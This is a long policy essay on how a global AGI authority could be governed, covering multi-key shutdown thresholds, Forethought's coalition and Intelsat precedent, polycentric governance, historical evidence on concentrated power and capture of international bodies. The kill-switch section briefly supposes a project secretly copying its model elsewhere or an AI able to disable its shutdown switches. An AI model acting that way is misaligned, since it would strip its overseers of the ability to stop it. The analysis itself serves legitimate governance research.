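Each additional party whose consent is required makes abuse less likely but paralysis more likely. Suppose that five parties each hold a key and decide independently. Each has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to a proposed abuse, and a 10 per cent chance of refusing or failing to answer when a real emergency calls for a shutdown.

| Consents required, out of five | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a needed shutdown fails |
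|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

No row is best for both purposes. If abuse could lead to permanent tyranny while a failed shutdown would only cause a delay, four keys look better than three. If the emergency is a plague that spreads within days, two may be better. The probabilities are invented, and a frightening attack could make them much worse by persuading all five parties at once to approve something they would normally reject.

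The authority could require different numbers of keys for different orders, perhaps two of the five to pause a training run for a week and all five to extend its own powers. Two members could still abuse their power to pause by ordering repeated pauses to hold back a competitor. A limit on repeated pauses would prevent that, but it would reduce safety if the danger outlasted the limit.

### A coalition of democracies

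MacAskill and Hadshar would divide power among governments. In a footnote to their note on world government, they assume that the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn an AGI project into an autocracy. If n leaders have to cooperate to do it, and their inclinations are independent, the risk is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16 per cent with four leaders.

The leaders' risks are not independent, however. If a tenth of each leader's risk came from a shared cause, such as a political movement that won elections in all four countries, the combined risk would be about 2.1 per cent, thirteen times as high as if the risks were independent. One reader of the note considered this a serious weakness, because people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with opponents at home. Voters might treat national elections as contests for control of the coalition, which would then have a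 single point of failure. The reader wanted an arrangement that could withstand as many simultaneous failures as possible.

The voting rules determine how many leaders have to cooperate. Forethought's detailed proposal has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. Votes are proportional to shares in the project, of which the United States gets 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing share 10 per cent, and later members and companies can buy the remaining 23 per cent. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the leader of the United States can pass them alone.

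Major decisions include when to release a model, whose orders it should obey and how to amend the treaty. In the proposal's summary, these require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. An American president would then need the support of at least five of the eight other founders. If each leader has MacAskill and Hadshar's 20 per cent chance, independently of the others, the risk is about 0.2 per cent. But the draft treaty attached to the proposal requires only the votes. Companies can buy shares but get no votes for them. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and those shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough to make every major decision alone. Forethought presents the text as a rough draft that is almost certainly wrong in its details, but leaving out the clause on the founders' agreement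 could remove the main safeguard.

MacAskill and Hadshar give several reasons for leaving most of the world out at first. The United States would probably refuse to join a project in which it was easily outvoted, and might go ahead alone. They also want the people with a say to hold a variety of moral views. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million citizens increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold, while moving from a coalition of democracies to all of humanity increases it only about tenfold. This comparison measures variety and does little to address fairness to the roughly seven billion people who would have no vote.

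Their most controversial reason is that a global democracy might choose authoritarian rule. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the military. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31 per cent. The survey appears to be Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which covers the same countries and uses almost the same wording. Pew does not give the 64 per cent figure, and its median for all 24 countries is 31 per cent. The higher number may come from weighting countries by population, because 85 per cent of Indians approved of at least one of the two systems.

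Approval in a survey is also weak evidence of how people would vote on a world constitution. When Pew Research Center asked what would improve democracy in their country, hardly anyone proposed replacing it with something undemocratic. The share reached 1 per cent only in Greece, Israel and Spain. Approval of undemocratic rule exists in likely member countries too. In Britain, 47 per cent of people with below-median incomes approved of a strong leader or military rule.

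Within the coalition, Forethought would fix each country's voting weight in advance. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by rapidly creating new citizens, perhaps digital ones, once AGI made this possible. If each country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times the voting power per person of the United States. Fixed weights avoid both problems, but they could become very unfair as populations changed, which is one reason to renegotiate them.

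Countries outside the project need a reason not to interfere with it. A country that expected to lose its independence might steal the model, take dangerous short cuts to catch up or bomb the data centres. The draft treaty therefore offers countries in good standing a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that the project will not violate their sovereignty. In return, they must not attack members or train very large models without permission. Countries can easily check their share of the profits, but the promise of sovereignty is harder to rely on because it matters most when the project has become strong enough to break it. Members would also decide who is in good standing, and could use that decision to punish a country for something unrelated to AI.

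### The Intelsat precedent

Much of this design comes from Intelsat, an international organisation that built and ran the first global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces Intelsat's origins to the space race. In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in human spaceflight but ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a success that would also impress poorer countries. The likely alternative was a private system owned by AT&T, the American telephone company, which would have had little reason to serve those countries.

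Congress created a company called COMSAT in 1962 to build a satellite network with other countries. Two years later, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system. The United States started with 60.1 per cent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent. COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to develop the technology.

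Washington could block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not prevent it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

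The 60-day rule is a clever way to handle the difficulty of getting members' consent, because it relaxes a strict requirement only if they deadlock. It suits decisions about satellites better than emergencies, since sixty days could be far too long to wait before stopping a dangerous AI. A patient majority could also use the delay to wear down members who have a justified objection.

The interim agreement also obliged members to negotiate a permanent one. Talks began in 1969, the year Intelsat achieved global coverage. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40 per cent, began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat and made it easier to set up regional systems. The United States therefore accepted a time limit on its dominance and respected it. Competition from other satellites and from undersea cables later made the organisation less useful, and its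 members privatised it in 2001.

Intelsat is good evidence that a leading power will sometimes share an important technology it could build alone, but weaker evidence that the same power would later give up control of AGI. American negotiators expected their lead in satellites to shrink, so they traded influence they were likely to lose anyway for a fast agreement on good terms. Forethought concedes that a government that expects its lead in AI to grow may refuse that trade. Satellites also gave the United States no new way to force other countries to accept worse terms. Countries that disliked Intelsat could leave or build something else, as the Soviet Union did in 1971 with a small rival network. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce an AGI agreement against a member with a decisive advantage.

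### Many overlapping authorities

The political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom studied a different way of limiting power, polycentric governance, in which many authorities of different sizes overlap and none controls the rest. Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues applied the idea to American cities in 1961, when reformers wanted to merge the many small governments around each city into one. In the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom compared police departments and found that the best size depended on the task. Small departments generally patrolled similar neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, but crime laboratories benefited from serving a larger area. She later shared the Nobel prize in economics for showing how fishers, farmers and herders can manage shared resources without a central owner.

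A polycentric system for AI might have a treaty body that caps the largest training runs, national regulators that license products, and an independent network that collects reports of accidents. Courts and insurers would deal with ordinary harm. If a company captured the treaty body, the accident network could still publish evidence against it. One country could try a new rule, and others could copy it if it worked.

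Such a system can become centralised without anyone changing its rules if regulators copy one another or depend on the same equipment. Sastry and colleagues point out that a single company controls some steps in making advanced chips, so whoever controlled that company would have power over every authority that relied on its products.

The Ostroms' examples also involve mistakes that people can survive. Fishers who catch a neighbour taking too much can impose a small penalty and watch more closely next season. One release of an uncontrollable AI or an engineered germ might leave no chance to correct the mistake. For those dangers, a polycentric system still needs one rule that holds everywhere and somebody to enforce it. Other authorities can handle everything else, which leaves the enforcer fewer excuses to expand.

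### Whether the limits would hold

An authority strong enough to stop every government from building superintelligence may be strong enough to ignore its own charter. This is the main objection to all the proposals, and it is most serious for a joint project that builds AGI first and could become a world government in practice. Cotton-Barratt explains why well-meaning officials might want to break the rules. Most people behave well partly because others reward good behavior and punish bad behavior. A person with enough power no longer depends on anyone's approval, and subordinates stop delivering bad news. People willing to cut corners are also more likely to reach such a position.

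Cotton-Barratt therefore wants checks on individuals as well as on the institution. He thinks it may be especially important that nobody gains too much control over who else holds power, because a director who chooses the inspectors, auditors and board members can escape the charter's limits without changing it. Forethought's list of major decisions includes the choice of AI developer but does not mention senior appointments. If those counted as ordinary decisions, the United States could make them alone.

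One way to limit a global authority's power is to leave the use of force to its member governments. An inspectorate that can only report violations and ask governments to act has no army to turn against them. But the governments may disagree about a violation or ignore it. MIRI's draft treaty has this problem, since either leading power can veto a decision against itself.

Forethought's reply is to put half of the project's computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches for the data centres. If any one leader could use the switch, and each had a 2 per cent chance of doing so wrongly in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be 17 per cent a year. Requiring several leaders to agree would reduce that risk but make it easier for a conspiracy to block a justified shutdown. In a variant that Forethought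 thinks Washington might find easier to accept, each founding country would have its own share of the chips and be able to destroy only those. Neither version would help much once the project had secretly copied its model to other computers or had an AI that could disable the switches.

The founders could also train the AI to refuse orders that break the treaty. Forethought's draft would rule out the AI being loyal to any one person or country. This might be the strongest safeguard, since a dictator could not use the project's most powerful tool. But it works only if people can solve alignment and outsiders can check the result, and it would be only as secure as the voting requirement for changing the AI's instructions.

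Cotton-Barratt suggests that a few rival projects would be safer than one, because customers could demand proof that the systems had no secret loyalties, and the other projects could punish one that behaved badly. But the projects might collude. A reader of *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* doubted that rivals restrain one another even now, and complained that nobody had stopped OpenAI from departing from its charter. Another thought that incentives and oversight deserved as much attention as the number of projects. Forethought wants a joint project to have a temporary monopoly, so that its managers could slow down for a few months at the most dangerous point. Rival projects would lose much of that advantage.

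A fixed term could limit the damage from any of these failures, provided that the authority gives up its powers when the term ends. Forethought's draft requires a permanent agreement within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Waiting until after AGI would let negotiators use it to help design better institutions, but members would then be negotiating with a project that might no longer need their chips, staff or money. If members had to renew the agreement before the project could train each new generation of models, they could refuse while it still depended on them.

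## What the record of governments shows about concentrated power

Critics of a single global authority often cite the past conduct of governments. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok wrote that only states had caused human-made disasters that came close to Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. He concluded that a world state would make such killing easier.

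### Tabarrok's death tolls

Tabarrok's first example is the Mongol conquests of the thirteenth century, which he thinks may have killed more than a tenth of humanity. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) cites an estimate that China's population fell by about 30 million between 1223 and 1292. The world then had perhaps 400 million people, so China's loss alone would be 7 or 8 per cent, and deaths in Persia, Russia and central Asia could bring the total to 10 per cent. But population counts also fall when officials lose track of people. After the Han dynasty collapsed in the third century, the official count dropped from over 50 million to 7 million, while a modern estimate for the end of that century is 23 million. Tabarrok's figure is possible but towards the top of the plausible range.

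He also says the Thirty Years War (1618–48) killed nearly half the people of the Holy Roman Empire. Older German studies put the loss at a third or more, but recent historians such as Peter Wilson estimate 15 to 20 per cent. Disease and hunger killed far more people than soldiers did.

Tabarrok writes that the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's population. The political scientist Barbara Harff at first used estimates of 1.9 to 3 million dead out of about 7 million people, then lowered them after reading a CIA demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million. A fifth is therefore a reasonable figure for all deaths but too high for executions, because hunger, disease and overwork killed a large share of the victims.

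His figure of more than 100 million for the Soviet Union and communist China combined is probably too high. Historians' estimates of Stalin's victims range from about 9 million (Timothy Snyder) to 20 million (Robert Conquest). China's famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, and executions and political campaigns killed several million more. These estimates add up to roughly 30 to 70 million.

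The table compares some of these events, and two that Tabarrok leaves out, with the number of people alive at the time. The percentages are approximate.

| Event | Deaths | Share of world population | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongol conquests (China only) | 30 million | 7–8% | Conquest by a growing empire |
| Second World War | 60–80 million | 3% | War between states |
| Taiping Rebellion, 1850–64 | 20–30 million | 2% | Civil war inside an empire |
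| Thirty Years War | 5–8 million | 1–1.5% | War among rival rulers |
| Chinese famine, 1959–61 | 16.5–45 million | 0.6–1.5% | One government's policies |
| Khmer Rouge, 1975–79 | 1.2–3 million | Under 0.1% | One government's policies |

Governments, or rebels trying to found one, were responsible for every event in the table, so Tabarrok is right about who does the most harm. But conquest and war between states caused the two largest losses, and a world government would in principle prevent both once it existed. The Mongol conquests are also a warning about how such a government might arise, since the Mongols were trying to bring the known world under one ruler.

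### Rummel's count

The political scientist R. J. Rummel made the best-known attempt to measure the harm done by concentrated power. His thesis was that "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely". He coined the word democide for governments' murder of unarmed people, including genocide, massacre, deadly forced labour and deliberate famine. In *20th Century Democide*, he counted almost 170 million victims between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the 38.5 million who died in battle. He attributed about 1 per cent of these democide deaths to democracies.

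Rummel collected over 8,100 estimates from more than a thousand sources. He worked out a low and a high figure for each government, took a figure in between, and added these up to reach his totals. Harff, who admired the work, complained that Rummel almost always leaned towards the highest guesses. Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, checked the figures for communist Yugoslavia and found that they relied largely on hearsay and highly biased authors. Rummel's middle estimate was much too high and conflicted with his own data on how many people Yugoslavia had lost.

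Dulić also rejected Rummel's assumption that overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. An underestimate cannot go below zero, but an overestimate has no upper limit. If scholars' estimates for a massacre run from 100,000 to 900,000, the midpoint is 500,000. If one propagandist claims 1.9 million, the midpoint rises to 1 million. Rummel's figure of almost 40 million dead in the Soviet labour camps may be an example of this effect. Soviet archives record fewer than 2 million deaths in the camps under Stalin. The records are incomplete, partly because camps released some prisoners who were about to die, but these gaps could not account for most of the difference.

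Rummel's totals also depend on what he counts as murder. He first left out China's famine because he did not think the government had intended it. A later page on his website, also called *20th Century Democide*, adds 38 million deaths for that famine and 50 million for colonial rule, which raises the world total for the century to 262 million. Several colonial powers were democracies at home. If their colonial subjects' deaths counted against them, the democracies' share would be well above 1 per cent.

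The comparison with battle deaths is also misleading, since many of the 170 million people Rummel counts died partly because rival states were fighting. He classes the bombing of German and Japanese cities as democide, although it was part of a war between states. He also attributes nearly 21 million murders to Nazi Germany, and most of the victims lived in countries it had invaded. Rummel noted that most democides happen during or just after a war or revolution. Unchecked rulers also contributed to these deaths, and his totals cannot be used to separate the two causes.

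### Which governments kill

Statistical studies have tested which kinds of government are most likely to begin mass killing. Wayman and Tago (2010), in *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949-87*, followed states year by year and compared results from two lists of killings. The type of government generally made a significant difference when they used Rummel's list of democides, but not when they used a narrower list of genocides and politicides (campaigns to destroy a political group). Matthew Krain's *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* (1997) found that civil war was the most consistent predictor of genocide and politicide, and that such upheavals predicted them better than the concentration of power did.

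Harff concludes that power makes mass killing possible but is not its root cause. Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states in the world, yet it executes hundreds of people, not millions. Sri Lanka was a democracy in 1989–90, when its squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 members and suspected supporters of a rebel party.

The risk of mass killing may depend more on how power is divided inside a government than on whether it holds elections. *Rulers as Mass Murderers* reports less mass killing where other institutions can block the ruler's decisions, but no link with how many people take part in politics. *To Kill or to Protect* found that the effect of larger security forces on the risk of genocide in states in crisis depended on such limits. A government also needs the means to kill. According to *State failure, genocide and politicide reconsidered*, failed states have been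 less likely to begin a genocide or politicide since 1946. This is compatible with Krain's result, because a government fighting for survival has a motive for massacre but may be unable to carry one out if it has lost control of its army.

These results favour an authority with little force of its own and several bodies able to stop its director. But they are correlations among national governments, and countries with strong courts and parliaments differ from others in many other ways.

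### China's famine of 1959–61

The famine in China killed more people than any other in history. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5, 30 and 45 million dead. The estimates vary widely partly because nobody recorded the deaths reliably, so researchers have to estimate how many people would normally have died and how many deaths officials missed.

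By the late 1950s, the Chinese government controlled all food. It had merged private farms into collectives, closed the grain markets and banned households from storing grain. After each autumn harvest, officials took grain for the cities, for export and for reserves. Communal kitchens served villagers what was left, and villagers could not move to a district with more food.

In 1959 food production per person fell by about 15 per cent, which should not have caused mass starvation on its own. Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state had taken its share, the countryside still had about 2,300 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed about 800 to stay alive and about 1,900 for heavy work and healthy growth. The 800 figure looks too low to live on for months, but average supplies exceeded even the 1,900. To bring the average down to the survival level, officials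 would have had to take 73 per cent of the harvest, three to four times what they reported taking. Some villages must therefore have had far less food than others.

Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the government set its quotas. Officials fixed each region's quota in advance, using harvests two or more years old, and took a larger share from more fertile regions. Suppose a fertile region usually grows 250 tons of grain, a poorer one grows 170, and a city grows none. Each place needs 100 tons to survive. One year in five, both harvests fall by 20 per cent. The government wants each place to have the same amount on average, so it takes 106 tons from the fertile region and 29 from the poorer one every year. In a bad year, the fertile region grows 200 tons and keeps only 94, so people there starve. The poorer region grows 136 and keeps 107, while the city still receives about 134. The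 country has 336 tons, enough to give each place 112, but the government does not adjust the quotas.

The records fit this explanation. Across 19 provinces, death rates during the famine were higher where people grew more food per person, a pattern that appears in no other period the study covered. Officials may have falsified these figures, so Meng and colleagues also used the 1990 census to count survivors by birth year. In counties with better conditions for growing grain, unusually few people born during the famine were still alive.

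Meng and colleagues roughly calculate that the rigid quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths. The rest had other causes, many connected with the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise quickly. The campaign moved farm workers into other projects, such as steelmaking, and ambitious provincial leaders sent too much grain to the state. One study they cite attributes about 16 per cent of the deaths to this political zeal.

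In Mao's China, a committee of about seven people made nearly all the decisions about grain procurement. Counting a harvest often took more than a year, and a purge in 1957 had removed many of the statisticians. Mao cut the committee's meetings from twice a week to six times a year. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of the danger in July 1959, Mao dismissed him. Some leaders may have believed that production was still growing, so the famine may have been partly an error in good faith. But the government had punished people for reporting bad news, which made the error much harder to discover.

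China's government did not respond systematically to the famine until the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. In 1961 it sent grain back to the countryside, used up 30 million tons of reserves and began to import more grain than it exported. A world government that had made the same mistake everywhere would have had nobody to buy from. A body that regulated only AI could not starve anyone this way, but it might be just as slow to correct a limit it had set in advance using old information.

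### Sen on famine and democracy

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy. He credited a free press, which tells the government early that people are going hungry, and elections, which give ministers a strong motive to act. Preventing a famine is usually cheap, because most famines affect only a small part of the population, and the government can give those people food or paid work.

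Sen mainly compared China with India. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed 2 to 3 million people, while independent India has had severe droughts but no famine on that scale. When drought struck the state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, public works employed up to 5 million people, and deaths rose only modestly.

Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess tested Sen's reasoning in 2002 with data on 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. They found that state governments did more in response to crop failures and floods where newspapers had more readers and elections were more closely contested. A 1 per cent rise in newspaper circulation was associated with a 2.4 per cent rise in public food distribution. All 16 states were in one democracy, so differences in national government cannot explain this result. People in richer and better-educated states may buy more newspapers, and those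 states may also run better relief programmes, although Besley and Burgess tried to allow for this.

Amartya Sen's claim that famines do not occur in functioning democracies has apparent counterexamples. Sudan had an elected government in 1988, when perhaps 250,000 people died of hunger in the south during a civil war. Malawi had a smaller famine under an elected government in 2002. Defenders of Sen reply that neither country was a fully functioning democracy, but if every famine counts as proof that a democracy was not functioning, no evidence could refute the claim. A more modest version, that free elections and newspapers make large famines much less likely, has good support.

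Sen also saw that this protection against famine did not extend to everyday deaths from deprivation. In 1989, he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths every eight years outnumbered those in China's famine. Newspapers report a famine, but seldom the malnutrition and poor health care that kill people one at a time. Communist China, with no free press, had done much more than India to reduce these deaths.

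In 1960, India had over 400 million people under one national government, more than lived in all of western Europe. Its record suggests that accountability can protect people even in a very large country. If so, the danger of a world government would depend less on its size than on whether voters and reporters could hold it accountable.

### A united China and a divided Europe

China had a single government for more than half of the period from AD 1 to 1800. Europe had 37 states in 600 and 114 by 1300. After the fall of Rome, no empire held a large part of Europe together for more than a few decades. Ko and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain the difference and its effects.

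In the model, a continent is a line of people with one or more capitals on it. An army loses strength in proportion to the square of its distance from the capital. If its strength is 10 at the capital, it might be 9 one step away, 6 at two steps and 1 at three. Two states with capitals near opposite ends can therefore defend both ends better than an empire with one capital in the middle. If the only serious enemy is at one end, an empire does better, because it can put its capital near that end and pay for the army with taxes from the whole continent.

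Rival states also arm against each other, which is wasteful in peacetime but means that armies are already in place when an invader arrives. An emperor without rivals pays for only enough defence to prevent a revolt, and may find it cheaper to keep people content with low taxes. The model therefore predicts that an empire has fewer wars, lower taxes and faster growth in good times, but leaves more of its people exposed when it is invaded.

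History fits these predictions fairly well. In 1750, European governments collected an average of 58 grams of silver per person in taxes, while China's collected 12. Europe had more wars between states, but before 1750 only two European wars killed more than 5 million people, compared with five in China. The fall of the Yuan dynasty in the fourteenth century may have reduced China's population by up to a quarter. After the fall of Rome, Europe's only comparable population collapse was the Black Death, which war did not cause. The two regions' populations were about equally volatile before 400, when both had empires, and from 400 to 600, when both were divided.

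Ko and colleagues call the death tolls highly speculative and rely only on their rough size. A more serious difficulty is that China, being much closer to the grasslands of central Asia, faced a worse enemy. Nomads or people of nomadic origin played a part in each of its worst wars. Ko and colleagues estimate that each additional nomadic attack in a decade was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point rise in the long-run chance that China was united. If the attacks both killed people and pushed China towards unity, China would have had a single government and terrible losses even if unity did nothing to cause the losses.

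A world government would face no foreign invaders, so the model only partly applies to it. It would still face rebellions, and Ko and colleagues think the same reasoning covers internal collapse. With no rival to prepare for, a world government might also let its defences against other dangers decay.

### The end of the Ming voyages

Between 1405 and 1433, the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions across the Indian Ocean, some with more than 20,000 men, and reached East Africa. The Ming court then stopped the expeditions. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond made this the standard example of one decision binding a continent. He compared Zheng He with Christopher Columbus. Columbus found a sponsor in Spain after Portugal turned him down, but a Chinese captain who wanted to continue had no other court to ask.

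Many historians doubt that the decision mattered that much. Zheng He followed routes that merchants had used for centuries, and his voyages were meant to display the emperor's power and collect tribute, not to discover new lands. The voyages were very expensive, and the court had wars to fight on its northern border. One emperor had also created the fleet, at a time when private overseas trade was banned. A divided China might never have sent out a fleet that large.

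The court's power over the sea was also limited. Private merchants kept trading illegally, and after the government relaxed its ban in 1567, Chinese ships carried much of Southeast Asia's trade. The example shows that one government could end all official exploration from a whole region. It is weak evidence that the decision ended China's lead in technology, because that lead lasted in many fields long after 1433.

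### What rivalry and weak government cost

The two world wars killed roughly 75 to 100 million people, including civilians. Both grew out of rivalry between states that no higher authority could restrain. Europe's division may have limited its earlier collapses, but it was part of the cause of these wars. Small states do not necessarily have small wars, since alliances drew dozens of countries into each conflict.

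Governments have probably also saved many lives by suppressing private violence. The criminologist Manuel Eisner collected records suggesting that western Europe had 20 to 40 murders a year for every 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages, and about 1 by the mid-twentieth century. In a population of 500 million, a fall from 30 to 1 prevents 145,000 murders a year, or 14.5 million in a century, which is close to the lowest estimate of deaths in China's famine. Stronger courts and police were only part of the reason, since people also became richer and better educated. The decline also happened under rival states, so it supports having a government over every town more than having one over the whole world.

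Rival governments have been poor at stopping harms they all took part in. European ships carried about 12.5 million enslaved Africans towards the Americas. Defenders of the trade in Britain argued that if Britain gave it up, France and others would take it over. Britain banned it in 1807 anyway, but ending it across the Atlantic took another six decades, during which the British navy, the strongest in the world, seized slave ships and Britain pressed weaker countries into treaties. This supports the case for a dominant power, but only because Britain had turned against the trade. A world government in 1750 would probably have protected it, and British abolitionists would have had no independent country in which to win a ban first.

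Climate change has been harder still for governments to address. In 1992 they agreed to prevent dangerous warming, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now over 60 per cent higher than in 1990. A single authority could have taxed those emissions everywhere, though it might not have chosen to.

### Why history cannot settle the question

No government has ever ruled the world, so there were always other countries that could intervene. Foreign armies ended the rule of both the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Nobody knows how many more people either would have killed if no other country had existed. But rivals also gave rulers reasons for violence. Stalin justified forced industrialisation by the need to catch up with hostile powers, and Mao wanted China to overtake Britain in steel. A single global authority would not have these motives, but there would also be no foreign army to rescue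 the people it ruled.

The effects of a state's size, its type of government and the concentration of power within it are also hard to separate. China in 1959 was huge and totalitarian, and a handful of men planned its economy. Any of these might explain why so many people died in the famine. India shows that a large country can avoid famine, and Cambodia shows that the government of a small one can kill a fifth of its people. These cases suggest that checks on rulers matter more than size, but two countries are very little evidence. Comparing total deaths also makes small states look better than they should, because a policy that kills 3 per cent of the population kills about 20 million people in a country of 650 million and 300,000 in a country of 10 million.

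The worst cases are also linked. Meng and colleagues note that over 60 per cent of twentieth-century famine deaths occurred in economies without markets. The largest of these famines, in the Soviet Union, China and North Korea, happened under governments that had learned from one another. The existence of many separate states did not stop a disastrous farm policy from spreading, but it left other countries free to reject it.

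All of these governments also had police, armies and control over people's work or food, so their record is more relevant to a world state than to a treaty body.

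## How far existing international bodies have been captured

Several international bodies make binding rules, lend money or control access to something valuable, though none is as powerful as a single global authority over AI would be. Governments and companies have reasons to want influence over these bodies, and researchers can look for signs that those governments and companies have gained it.

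### The price of a Security Council vote

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions on a country or authorise a war. It has five permanent members with vetoes and ten temporary members, which serve for two years and cannot stand again immediately. A resolution needs nine votes, so even when all five permanent members agree, they need the support of at least four temporary members.

In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) tested whether temporary members profit from their seats. They compared the American aid each developing country received while on the council with what it received in other years, from 1946 to 2001. Aid was 59 per cent higher on average during a country's term, though this estimate was only just distinguishable from chance.

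Sorting the years by how many New York Times articles mentioned the council made the pattern clearer. In quiet years, members received essentially no extra aid. In the busiest third of years, their aid rose by nearly 170 per cent. Countries campaign for seats long in advance and cannot know whether a war will break out during their term, so luck largely decides who serves when votes are most valuable. Aid also rose in the year a country was elected to the council and fell back soon after it left. If membership had simply drawn attention to a country's poverty, the extra aid would probably have lasted longer.

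A typical developing country gained about $16 million a year from the United States, or $45 million in a busy year. Aid from UN agencies also rose in busy years, mostly through UNICEF, which Americans have always led. Kuziemko and Werker caution that donors had set aside some of the UN money for particular projects, so the United States was not necessarily spending other countries' contributions.

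Earlier studies could not show that money changed any votes on the UN Security Council. *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) came closer, using 36,550 votes on 2,530 council decisions between 1946 and 2015. Temporary members that voted with the United States all year received 42 per cent more American aid than countries outside the council. They also received 51 per cent more in loans from both the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. Members that disagreed even once in a year received no significant increase. The results held after allowing for how often each country agreed with the United States in the UN General Assembly, but an improvement in relations that year could explain both the extra aid and the votes.

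The United States mostly rewarded friendly members of the UN Security Council with direct aid, and less friendly ones through the IMF and the World Bank, where American voters and politicians were less likely to notice. In 1979, for example, Bangladesh was on the council and had begun to oppose the United States more often in the General Assembly. American aid to Bangladesh fell, but IMF loan commitments rose from nothing to $85 million. Governments can therefore use their influence over one international body to gain influence over another.

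The lending bodies' own rules seem to have limited these favours. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) covered 197 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that 34 per cent of temporary members took part in IMF programmes, compared with 28 per cent of other countries. Members' loans also came with fewer conditions, but were no larger. *Development Aid and International Politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) found a similar pattern at the World Bank, where members received more projects but not bigger loans. The 51 per cent increases in the later study are consistent with this, because its averages include years in which a country borrowed nothing, so more frequent loans would raise them.

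Financial pressure does not always secure votes on the UN Security Council. In 1990 Yemen voted against authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and lost all $70 million of its American aid. In 2003 the United States reportedly promised large rewards for supporting an invasion of Iraq, but it never found enough votes and invaded without the council's approval. If a global AI authority had a council like this one, its poorer members would probably face similar offers, especially in a crisis.

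### Aid and whaling

The International Whaling Commission is easier to study because it has only one subject. Any country can join for a modest fee, each member has one vote and nobody has a veto. In 1982 members voted to suspend commercial whaling. Japan has opposed the ban ever since, while the United States, Britain and France have supported it.

In *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations*, Dippel (2015) used the votes from 1991 to 2006 to work out which side each aid recipient was on, then compared how Japan and the three anti-whaling donors changed their aid when a country joined Japan's side. Japanese aid rose by about $9 per inhabitant after one year and another $9 after two, and stayed at that level. For an island of 100,000 people, the total increase is about $1.8 million a year. Aid from the other three donors fell by about $19 per inhabitant, but it had started falling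 before the country changed sides, so countries may have turned to Japan to replace Western aid they were already losing.

Japan has denied buying votes. In 2002 its deputy representative, Masayuki Komatsu, pointed out that anti-whaling India received 187 times as much Japanese aid as pro-whaling St Vincent and the Grenadines (Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002)). But India had about 10,000 times as many people, so St Vincent received roughly 50 times as much per person. Small countries often receive more aid per person from all donors, so Dippel's comparison over time is better evidence than either total.

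Some delegates were apparently open to offers from both sides. According to the Jamaica Observer's *Japanese vote buying the buzz of whaling meet* (2010), Sunday Times reporters posed that year as agents of a Swiss billionaire who wanted anti-whaling votes, and secretly filmed officials from six developing countries negotiating with them.

Japan's side in the International Whaling Commission grew quickly and included landlocked Mongolia and Mali, but it never ended the ban on commercial whaling. It narrowly won a symbolic vote in 2006, but lifting the ban required the support of 75 per cent of members (Inter Press Service, 2006). Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The 75 per cent rule protected whales because the ban was already in place. If an AI authority needed the same majority to tighten a limit on training, a company or country could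 block the change by winning over just over a quarter of the members.

### A ranking changed from inside

*Doing Business*, the World Bank's yearly ranking of how easy governments made it to run a company, could be changed without buying a vote. In 2021 the bank's board published an inquiry by a law firm that had reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes how China's position changed in October 2017, while the bank was asking its member governments for more capital.

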